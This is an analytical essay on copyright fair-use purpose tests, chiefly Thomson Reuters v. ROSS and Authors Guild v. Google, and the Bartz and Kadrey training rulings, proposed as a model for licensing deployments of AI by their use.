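# Judging AI by its use: legal tests of purpose and market effect as a model for licensing AI deployments

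## What a purpose test is, and what it would mean to license uses of AI

A purpose test is a legal rule under which the same technical act is lawful or unlawful depending on what it is for. Many purpose tests also weigh market effect, meaning the harm or benefit that a use brings to the market for someone else's work or product. Such rules are older than artificial intelligence (AI) and are found in copyright, medical product law, export control and arms control. A regulator could apply the same method to AI by issuing use permits instead of approving or blocking a model as such. A use permit allows a named party to use a technology for a stated purpose under stated conditions.

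Two American copyright cases show how much the purpose of copying can affect whether it is lawful. Starting in 2004, Google scanned more than 20 million library books, many of them still in copyright, without asking the authors. It copied each book whole and built an index that lets anyone find which books contain a given word and read a few lines around it. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that this was lawful because the search tool served a different purpose from the books and gave readers no real substitute for buying them.

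ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, also copied text to build a search tool. It copied headnotes, the short statements of legal points that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, write to accompany court opinions. A contractor turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and ROSS used these to train an AI system it planned to sell, which found relevant passages in court opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia that the copying was unlawful, because ROSS aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used its headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

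Google copied millions of entire books, while the judgment against ROSS rests on 2,243 headnotes, so the amount of copying does not explain the difference. Both courts applied fair use, the US copyright defence that weighs four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. The principle appears in the official summary of the Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023): "The same copying may be fair when used for one purpose but not another."

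### Six questions to ask of any purpose test

Purpose tests differ a good deal in how they work. Six questions bring out the differences:

1. Which act does the decision-maker judge?
2. Whose purpose counts: the maker's, the seller's or the user's?
3. What evidence proves the purpose?
4. Which effects does the decision-maker weigh?
5. Who decides?
6. Does the decision come before the act or after it?

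Copyright courts define the use they are judging narrowly, so a ruling on one use of a work can leave its other uses open. In the Warhol case, the photographer Lynn Goldsmith had licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine for one-time use as an artist's reference. Andy Warhol made 16 works from it. Decades later, his foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000 to illustrate a magazine about Prince. The Supreme Court judged only that licence and expressed no opinion on the creation, display or sale of the original works.

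The Google case raised the question of whose purpose counts, because Google let each participating library download digital copies of the books that library had supplied. The plaintiffs argued that libraries might misuse the copies. The Second Circuit replied that a speculative possibility of misuse did not make Google liable. On that reasoning, a supplier is responsible for its own purpose, not for everything a customer might do. This approach will be harder to apply to AI products, since the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the person using that product may each have a different purpose.

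Fair use is an objective inquiry into what someone does with a work, so a statement of good intentions would probably not help a defendant much. In ROSS's case, the evidence included advertisements comparing its platform with Westlaw, and the fact that some law firms had switched from one to the other. In Google's case, the most useful evidence was the product's design. Each search showed at most three "snippets" per book, each normally an eighth of a page, and Google turned snippets off for dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. Researchers hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers spent weeks running searches to see how much text they could extract. They never reached 16 percent of a book, and they recovered mostly scattered fragments.

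Copyright courts weigh mainly economic effects. According to *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2015), the U.S. Copyright Office's one-page summary of the ruling, the court accepted that Google's search tool might cause "some loss of sales" but still found it lawful because disjointed snippets were unlikely to substitute significantly for the book. None of the four fair use factors concerns whether a use is dangerous, so a permit scheme for AI would have to take its safety standards from another branch of law.

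### Rules about uses, models, developers and conduct

Licensing uses is one of several ways to regulate AI, and the alternatives differ in what triggers the rule.

Use-based regulation applies to an AI system according to what people use it for. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of Texas House Bill 1709, which state legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have covered AI systems making decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare, or to opportunities such as employment. It would have required developers, distributors and all users except small businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of "decision" as so broad that an employer might have needed an impact assessment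 to post a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm there selects who sees it. Defining the regulated act is as awkward for AI uses as it is for copyright.

Model-based regulation looks at properties of the model, such as its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) or its tested capabilities. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and, after a later amendment, at a cost of at least $100 million. The bill would have required developers of such models to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, whatever their customers did with the models. A numerical threshold is attractive because, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, nobody can enforce or comply with a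 rule about a category of product without a way to tell which products belong to it.

Entity-based regulation applies to developers with certain characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach, offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The resulting duties could include some that have little to do with any particular model, such as how a company vets its staff or protects its technical secrets.

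Existing statutes mix these triggers. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) uses the same figure of 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model", counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

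Recent proposals in Congress take a similar approach. The FRONTIER Act, which two Republican representatives proposed in July 2026 with Democratic support, would set duties that vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft would go further and let the federal government stop a model it considers unsafe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Use permits would therefore depart from the direction of American law so far on the most capable models.

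Use-based rules are easy to confuse with conduct-based rules, which punish a harmful result whatever tool produced it. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not it involves software. Dean Ball drew this distinction in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional published in May 2024, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and had the model guess his emotional state. The European Union's AI Act forbids using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban is a use-based rule with a purpose test inside it, because the same function is lawful or unlawful depending on the setting and the purpose.

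Ball objects that people are free to read one another's faces, so he sees no obvious reason to forbid software from doing so. Under the conduct-based approach he prefers, the inference itself would be lawful, and the law would apply only if someone then did something independently illegal, such as discriminating against an employee. Unlike a manager, however, software can watch every face in a building all day, a difference in scale that the comparison leaves out.

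Ball also asks whether ChatGPT is now unlawful in European schools, given that any pupil could ask it to read a face. The wording of the ban suggests a partial answer. It covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose" and using a system to infer emotions, which seems to leave a general assistant lawful in a school until somebody uses it that way. If so, responsibility falls largely on the user, who is the hardest for a regulator to monitor. A commenter under the post, apparently one of the writers Ball was criticising, raised a different problem, which is that conduct rules still apply to everyone, whereas a compute threshold applies to only a few laboratories.

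### Why a general-purpose model has no purpose at release

A model, such as GPT-4o, is the product of training and consists largely of numerical weights that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A deployed system, such as ChatGPT, is what people use. It combines one or more models with software, instructions, connected tools and data, and the computing power to run them.

The distinction matters for safety as well as for law. The same model often performs better on hard problems when its operator gives it more computing time, so its abilities are not fixed when training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent without any dangerous biological knowledge, and the other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that safety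 is often better understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model than of the model itself.

Purpose also belongs more naturally to systems than to models. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, organised the law around the intended purpose of an AI system, according to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a collection of legal definitions of AI. The enacted text also has a category for general-purpose models, which it defines partly by their ability to be integrated into many downstream systems. California similarly defines a "foundation model" by its broad training data, the generality of its output, and its adaptability to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Both definitions identify these models by their lack of a particular purpose.

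A drug company markets a drug as a treatment for some condition, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list in advance all the uses it may later have, such as drafting contracts, writing software or tutoring children. The California law requires developers to publish the "intended uses" of a new frontier model. But it also defines deployment as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and in each case someone other than the developer chooses the purpose.

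A licence for uses would therefore have to apply after the model's release, when an organisation builds the model into a system or uses that system. A hospital's permit to read scans with such a system would not determine whether a bank could use the same model to assess loans.

### Deciding before the act and after it

Google scanned books without permission, and the law did not require it to ask, because fair use is an affirmative defence. The copier acts first, the rights holder sues, and the copier then has to prove that the use was fair. Courts decide case by case and avoid bright-line rules. Lawyers call this kind of judgment ex post, meaning after the act. A licence is ex ante, meaning the applicant must satisfy an authority before acting. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear power as an example, where each site needs an operating licence and is inspected continuously afterwards.

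When courts judge a use only after it begins, the ruling can come years later. Authors sued Google in September 2005. A district court rejected a proposed settlement in 2011 and ruled for Google in 2013, and the appeal ended in October 2015, eleven years after scanning began. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and the appeals court rejected ROSS's appeal in September 2026. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* described ROSS as defunct while that appeal was pending. Most start-ups lack the resources that let Google carry on through a decade of legal uncertainty.

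A court gains information by waiting. By 2015 the judges could examine a working product, its actual restrictions and the results of a determined attempt to get around them. They still qualified their ruling, finding no unreasonable risk from hackers "at this time and on the record before us" and approving the snippets only as Google then presented them. An authority deciding in 2004 would have had only a plan and a promise, but it could have turned the promise into conditions. Google's own limits on the length of snippets and the kinds of book are much like those a regulator might have written into a permit, which it could have withdrawn if Google relaxed them.

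The two approaches also differ in what happens before anyone has ruled on an activity. Under an ex post defence, the activity goes ahead and courts compensate for harm later if they can, which is tolerable when the harm is lost book sales. Under a permit system, the activity has to wait for approval, which delays useful and harmful applications alike.

People must also be able to apply an ex ante rule in advance. The California law, as reproduced in AGORA, directs the state's Department of Technology to consider this when it reviews the definitions each year. The department must ask whether developers can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power and revenue meet both criteria reasonably well, but purpose meets them less well because the best evidence of it is conduct that has not yet taken place.

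Courts mostly apply purpose tests as a defence for someone who has already acted. Licensing a use of AI would mean deciding whether to allow it before it begins, for a named user and a stated purpose, on the evidence available at that point. We need to determine from the legal precedents whether purpose tests can be rebuilt for such decisions.

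## The first appeals court ruling on AI training: Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit in Philadelphia became the first US federal appeals court to decide whether copying protected text to train an AI system is fair use. ROSS Intelligence's legal search engine had a single purpose and one obvious competitor, so the case shows how a purpose test works on AI under favourable conditions. The judges applied the four factors that Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 107) in 1976, with no special rule for AI.

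### The four factors

Judges deciding whether a use is fair must consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work, with stronger protection for creative works than for factual ones;
3. how much of the work the copier took, in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

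Congress did not rank the factors, but purpose and market effect now dominate. Much of this goes back to *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The Supreme Court held that a rap group's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use even though the group sold it for profit. The Court said that a use is transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character, and that the other factors matter less the more transformative the use is. It also tied purpose to market effect. Lost sales count against a parody only if people buy it as a substitute for the original, not if its criticism puts them off the song.

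*Authors Guild v. Google* extended this reasoning to copying by machine, since a search index does not replace the books it covers. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court let Google reuse about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform in its Android phone software, because Google took only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills to a new system. *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) made the defence harder to win. If two uses share the same or a highly similar purpose and the second is commercial, the first factor will probably count against the copier, unless the copier has another justification. According to *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), a review of recent rulings by the law firm Debevoise, courts since *Warhol* have wanted a clear reason for the copying and a new use that does not substitute for the original in the market. Courts therefore now consider substitution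 under the first factor as well as the fourth.

### What ROSS copied

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers search court opinions by typing a question in plain language. ROSS had about ten million opinions to search, all free of copyright, but it still needed examples to teach the software which passages answer which questions.

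A contractor, LegalEase Solutions, and its subcontractor Morae Global produced about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed one legal question and offered four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Westlaw headnotes link to the passages they summarise, and Judge Montgomery-Reeves notes that the "great" passages were most often these linked passages. The memos thus drew on both the Westlaw editors' wording and their matching of legal points to passages. The finished search engine did not generate text or display headnotes.

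Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, first ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* recounts that he had largely refused summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in 2023 because the parties disputed the facts. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo questions closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. Bibas changed his mind after comparing the questions with the headnotes and the opinions, finding 2,243 headnotes for which no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

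Accounts of the case often give a figure for the share of Westlaw that ROSS took. In its petition to appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) put the share used in training at 0.076 percent of more than 28 million headnotes, or about 21,000. Markus Brinsa, who writes about AI governance, gives 0.08 percent in his account of the ruling, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026). ROSS's percentage seems to cover everything that ROSS says went into training. Bibas found infringement for only 2,243 headnotes, which is about 0.008 percent of 28 million.

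On appeal, ROSS did not contest that its contractors, LegalEase and Morae, had copied the headnotes, or that their copying was attributable to ROSS. The judges noted both points in a footnote and did not have to rule on them. A developer that did contest responsibility might fare differently, which matters if companies split up their supply chains to hide their purpose. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS had turned to LegalEase only after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*.

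The judges also held that copyright protects headnotes, because an editor chooses which point of law to state, which facts to include and how to phrase the result. As Brinsa reports, they left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim would qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did so. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that this part of the ruling misapplies the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the underlying idea. The criticism has some force, because an editor who must state a legal rule briefly and accurately has little freedom in wording it.

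### Why training was not a new purpose

ROSS's main argument was that it used the headnotes for a different purpose than Westlaw's customers, who read them. ROSS converted the headnotes into numerical data about the relationships among legal words, as Ropes & Gray's *Does Training an AI Model Using Copyrighted Works Infringe the Owners' Copyright* (2025) explains, and its own customers saw only public law. Courts had excused such hidden copying before. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), for example, a federal appeals court let a games company copy Sega's code to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console.

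The Third Circuit accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But the judges considered the purpose of the training and concluded that the use was "minimally transformative" at best. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a platform that does the same. Even the intermediate step of training was not unique to ROSS, because Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus.

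This part of the ruling depends on how broadly one describes ROSS's purpose. If it was to teach software to recognise a responsive passage, it differed from the purpose of a headnote, which is to inform a reader, but if it was to help lawyers find law, the two purposes were the same. Warhol directs courts to the specific use in dispute but does not settle how broadly they should describe its purpose.

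The judges had good reason to look at the final product. Companies rarely train a model for its own sake, and if training always counted as a new purpose, any company could gain a new purpose by putting a model between the copy and the product. But a broad enough description makes almost any two uses look alike. Google's index and the books in it both help people find information, yet the judges in the Google case treated searching and reading as different purposes. Authors Alliance (2025) had urged the Third Circuit to favour uses with a distinct purpose, and ROSS would have had one if its use had been described more narrowly.

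ROSS also relied on the Google case. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor Is Not Fair* pointed out that Bibas had left the case out of his analysis of whether the use was transformative. The appeals judges did consider it on that question. By Brinsa's account, they distinguished it because Google's tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead readers to buy the books. ROSS's tool sent nobody to Westlaw, and the company admitted that it wanted to replace Westlaw.

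The same court had set a more awkward precedent in April 2026, in a dispute between the American Society for Testing and Materials, a non-profit that writes technical standards, and UpCodes, a company that published some of those standards without permission after governments had made them law. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial judge had found that UpCodes's fair use defence was likely to succeed, and the Third Circuit upheld his refusal to order the company to stop. UpCodes was a for-profit company that published entire standards to anyone who wanted them, whereas ROSS published none of the headnotes. ROSS's lawyer argued at the June hearing that the UpCodes decision required the judges to rule in ROSS's favour, according to the transcript filed by the Third Circuit (2026).

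The two results are probably compatible. The standards had become law, so anyone who wanted to know the law needed their exact text, but a lawyer can read a court opinion without the headnotes. The UpCodes ruling was also only a preliminary prediction of who would win. Still, UpCodes copied more openly than ROSS and fared better, which shows that the judges gave much more weight to purpose than to the act of copying.

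### Ease and necessity

A copier whose purpose is not new can still offer another justification, which in the software cases was necessity. Sega's rival had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect. ROSS's contractors could have written their questions directly from the ten million opinions, but headnotes were, in a phrase from the evidence, "an easy way" to frame them. Brinsa quotes the judges' response: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

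The distinction depends on whether the copier could have achieved the same purpose without the copied work. A decision-maker can often determine this from evidence about the alternatives, without guessing at anyone's state of mind. ROSS's alternative was slower and presumably more expensive, but the judges gave that no weight.

Necessity is harder to judge when a developer needs a great deal of text but no particular item. Removing any one novel from a language model's training data would barely change the model, but developers could not build it without any books, articles or web pages. Judges who assess necessity one work at a time would find almost none of this copying necessary, while judges who assess the whole collection might find much of it necessary. ROSS had a free substitute for everything it copied, so its case gives little guidance on which approach is right.

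### The amount taken and the harm to the market

The second factor slightly favoured ROSS, because headnotes are published and largely factual. It made little difference to the result.

The two courts disagreed on the third factor. Bibas had decided it for ROSS because the company's users never saw a headnote. He followed the Google case, where the judges cared less about how much Google copied than about how much text its search tool showed readers. By Brinsa's account, the appeals judges asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed, and found that it had because the opinions were freely available and the purpose was not transformative. They added that each headnote is a complete work, so it did not help ROSS that it took only a small fraction of the collection. On that reasoning, the difference between 0.08 and 0.008 percent does not affect the outcome.

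The fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The size of the actual loss mattered little because the statute refers to the *potential* market. ROSS could have taken customers for only a few years, since it closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, but its executives had hoped the product would serve as a substitute for Westlaw. That hope counted against ROSS twice, as evidence that its purpose was similar to Westlaw's and that its product would harm Westlaw's market.

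In its brief, Thomson Reuters (2025) had also claimed harm to a market for training material and to the licensing of Westlaw content. Bibas had accepted that ROSS could affect a potential market for AI training data. Such arguments risk being circular, because a developer who trains without paying deprives the owner of a licence fee only if the law requires a licence, which is the question the court has to answer. Substitution for an existing product is a firmer basis for finding harm.

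A rival could have built the same search engine using questions its own lawyers wrote, and won the same customers from Westlaw without infringing copyright. Losing customers to a better or cheaper product is ordinary competition, and it became relevant here only because ROSS had built its product with copied material. Under a permit scheme for AI, the lost business would often have no connection to copying. If an authority simply asked whether a proposed use would take business from existing firms, it would protect those firms from competition.

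ROSS also argued that its copying served the public. Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports ROSS's claims that it had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice. The judges in *Google v. Oracle* had weighed similar public benefits, but ROSS still lost.

### What the ruling means for generative models

Rightsholders hope to use the ruling well beyond legal search. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, titled his article *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Their best argument is that the judges did not treat training as a separate purpose. If courts look at the product instead, a model that writes news summaries might share a purpose with the newspapers it was trained on. *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no 'ordinary copyright case'* (2026),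 in World IP Review, predicts that plaintiffs and judges will reuse the court's framing in other disputes.

AI companies can use the same reasoning in their defence. They argue that generative systems transform what they learn from into something new, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). ROSS's engine returned existing passages to the same kind of customer that Westlaw serves, whereas a general assistant may write code for one person and plan a holiday for another. If a court judges purpose by the product, one with thousands of uses looks much less like a replacement for any single source. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reports that even Thomson Reuters' brief left room for fair use in other AI training cases.

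Three weeks before the ruling, the technology writer Mike Masnick argued in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) that AI training is fair use, endorsing a Justice Department brief in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. He warned that a contrary rule would also endanger search engines, book scanning and text mining for research. The Third Circuit's reasoning seems less dangerous to those activities than he feared, because it left the Google precedent intact and distinguished ROSS's copying by its purpose. But it gives little support to the view that copying is harmless as long as no human reads the copy.

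The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. It did not decide whether producing new text is a different purpose from that of the training material, or how to judge a model that competes with its sources in some uses and not in others. It also did not have to consider market dilution, the theory that a large volume of AI output can harm the market for a work without copying it. One California trial judge had endorsed that theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and another had rejected it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Judges elsewhere, including those hearing the case against OpenAI in New York, can choose whether to follow it.

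### The six questions applied to ROSS

| Question | Answer in the ROSS case |
|---|---|
| Which act did the judges examine? | Copying 2,243 headnotes to train one search engine |
| Whose purpose counted? | That of ROSS, which built and sold the product; ROSS accepted responsibility for its contractors' copying |
| What evidence proved the purpose? | Advertisements, prices, executives' hopes and what the product did |
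| Which effects did they weigh? | Mainly substitution for Westlaw |
| Who decided? | A trial judge without a jury, then three appeals judges |
| Before the act or after it? | After it, and five years after the product had closed |

ROSS's purpose was unusually easy to prove. ROSS compared itself with Westlaw in its advertisements and set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its product had one function, so the judges did not have to decide which of several uses the copying had served. There was also evidence of bad faith. Brinsa describes a footnote about ROSS's attempts to get into Westlaw. In one, ROSS used the login of a law firm that had invested in the company, after hearing that this broke Westlaw's terms. In another, an employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice. The judges said that this counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

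An authority considering a use permit for ROSS before it trained its system would have had less evidence, since there were no advertisements yet and no customers had switched. It could still have asked what the product was for and where the training questions would come from. The answer to the second question would have revealed the problem, and the authority could have removed it by requiring the contractors to write their questions from the opinions alone. Meeting that condition would have taken ROSS some time and money, but probably far less than the lawsuit did.

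## Training generative models: one act with many later uses

ROSS trained its system for one product, so the judges could infer the purpose of the copying from that product. The developer of a general-purpose model copies millions of works for one training run, and only some of the model's later uses compete with those works. To determine the purpose of this copying, a court has to decide whether to consider the training itself, everything people later do with the model, or only the use in dispute.

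The US Copyright Office and two federal judges in northern California each considered this problem between 9 May and 25 June 2025. All three thought that training a generative model can be transformative. They disagreed about whether it matters that the model can produce works that compete with those it was trained on.

### The Copyright Office's range of uses

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) is a study of training that drew on more than 10,000 public comments. Courts do not have to follow it, as Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025) noted in *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use*. Its standing is also uncertain for political reasons. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the Office released it a day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and a day before the administration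 reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. The Office called the document a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one soon, but none had appeared by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025).

The U.S. Copyright Office argues that "compiling a dataset or training alone is rarely the ultimate purpose" of copying, so one has to ask what the dataset and the model are for. The Office relied partly on the Google case, where the judges considered the search tool that the scans made possible, not just the scanning.

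The Office concluded that training a model on a large and varied collection "will often be transformative". Copies of Raymond Chandler's *The Big Sleep* in several languages have little in common with a model that translates emails or corrects grammar. But the Office said the degree of transformation depends on what the finished model can do and how its developer deploys it.

One end of the range includes models for research, and closed systems that confine a model to a task that replaces none of the originals, such as a model trained on books, articles and social media posts that a company uses only to moderate content. The other end includes an image model that a developer trains further on pictures from a popular animated series and then offers as a way to draw its characters. Many uses fall between the two. The Office considers training a model on sound recordings to generate new ones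 "at best, modestly transformative", because the output is meant to satisfy the same listeners. It would view the same model more favorably if the developer used it to remove distortion from recordings, even though the training data and the copying would be identical.

Output controls can change where a system falls on this range. Developers block some prompts, train models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, instruct them not to name protected characters, and screen their outputs. The Office reasons that when these controls work, the system is less able to serve the purpose of the originals, so the training may be more transformative. A filter installed after training can therefore affect whether the earlier copying was lawful, much as Google's limits on snippets helped to justify its scanning.

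Developers and copyright holders disagree about how well the controls work. Meta argued in court that nobody could get its Llama model to produce more than 1 percent of any work. Music publishers suing Anthropic alleged that its models returned identical or nearly identical copies of their works, and that users could easily evade its guardrails. Filters outside the model also protect only the developer's own service. If a company publishes its model's weights, other people can run the model without those filters.

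### Market dilution

The U.S. Copyright Office recognised three ways training can harm the market for a work. The model may produce copies that replace sales of the original. The developer may avoid paying for a licence it could reasonably have bought. And the model's output may dilute the market, even if none of it resembles any particular work. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, the Office expects people to buy fewer of the human-written ones the model was trained on, and to have more trouble finding them.

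The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory". It relied on the wording of the fourth factor, which covers any "effect" on the potential market. It also mentioned royalties, because streaming services divide a pool of money among the songs people play. In its real-world example, prosecutors had charged a musician who collected more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. Because the streams were fraudulent, the case is weak evidence of whether real listeners prefer AI music.

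Meta and other developers replied that the fourth factor protects a work from substitutes, not a whole genre from new entrants. Courts had reasoned similarly when they let companies copy software to make competing games. Authors Alliance said in its comments to the Office that it knew of no fair use case that had defined market harm so broadly.

Causation is also a problem. Commenters told the Office about image and music generators trained only on licensed or public domain material, such as Adobe's Firefly. A novel-writing model built that way could flood the market just as much, and no author would have a claim. Dilution is an effect of unlicensed copying only to the extent that the copying made the output better, cheaper or more plentiful than it would have been without it. The difference may be large in practice, since developers say they cannot license everything they need, but somebody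 would have to measure it.

### Bartz and Kadrey

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first of the two California rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, on 23 June 2025. Three authors had sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their books. They did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Alsup accepted for the purposes of the ruling that the models had memorised the books, but software between the models and the public kept the text from reaching users. He called the training use transformative, "spectacularly so", and said infringing output would have made it a different case.

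The authors also argued that Anthropic did not need their books. Alsup agreed that Anthropic could have trained its models on other books, or on none. But he held that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, and that since training required so many works, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next". He thus assessed necessity for the whole collection. The ROSS ruling leaves open whether to assess it that way.

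Alsup assumed the authors were right that AI would cause an explosion of rival works, but held that this did not count as harm under copyright law. He said that copyright exists to encourage original works, not to shield authors from competition, and that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competitors.

Two days later his colleague Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, reached the same result in a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's use of their books to train Llama. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but he gave market harm more weight than purpose. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he rejected the comparison with student writers. The Copyright Office had rejected it the month before, noting that a student may not copy a whole library to learn from it, and that a model can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

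The comparison is weakest on scale, because one well-taught pupil has almost no effect on the market for novels, while a model may write for millions of people at once. But Alsup's argument does not depend on scale. If competition from non-infringing works is not a harm that copyright addresses, the amount of it does not matter.

Chhabria thought that dilution would make training on copyrighted works unlawful in most cases, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). His comment concerned other cases and is not binding. The plaintiffs before him had almost no evidence. The Mass Law Blog recounts that their complaint did not mention dilution, and that they offered no expert analysis of lost sales and relied mainly on press reports of AI novels "flooding Amazon". Meta produced data showing that releasing its model had not affected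 sales of their books. According to a passage quoted in Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025), any usable evidence of dilution would have required a jury to consider the fourth factor. Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge* quotes Chhabria's remark that the plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments" and his warning that he had not declared Meta's conduct lawful.

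Even a well-prepared plaintiff might struggle to supply the missing evidence. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* included Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, whose readers are unlikely to settle for a machine-written alternative. Dilution would probably do more harm to little-known writers in crowded genres, or to people who give up before publishing anything, and neither harm would show up in established authors' sales. It would also be hard to separate the effect of one company's model from the effects of others. Fair use law eases this problem because judges ask what would happen if the conduct became widespread.

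Both judges refused to count the fees that authors might have earned from training licences as market harm. The U.S. Copyright Office would count them wherever a licensing market exists or seems likely to develop. It thought such a market more plausible for record companies and news publishers than for people who post comments online.

### Pirated books and the Anthropic settlement

Anthropic lost on a different part of the case. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, starting with the Books3 collection in early 2021. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. Anthropic argued that all this copying had one purpose, to train models.

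Alsup separated the copies by use. The scans of purchased books were lawful because each replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed. Anthropic had put the pirated copies in a permanent library for any use that might arise, and it kept even books it had decided never to train on. Alsup held that building such a library was a separate use and not a fair one. Anthropic's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose".

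Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from similar pirate sites differently. He held that the downloading was transformative because Meta's ultimate purpose in using the books was transformative. The Copyright Office took a middle position, that knowingly training on pirated works counts against the developer but does not decide the matter. The judges may have differed partly because of the facts, since Alsup emphasised that Anthropic had kept books it did not intend to use. But the difference also depends on how many separate acts a judge divides the copying into, because a lawful final purpose can excuse much more if the judge treats all the copying as one act.

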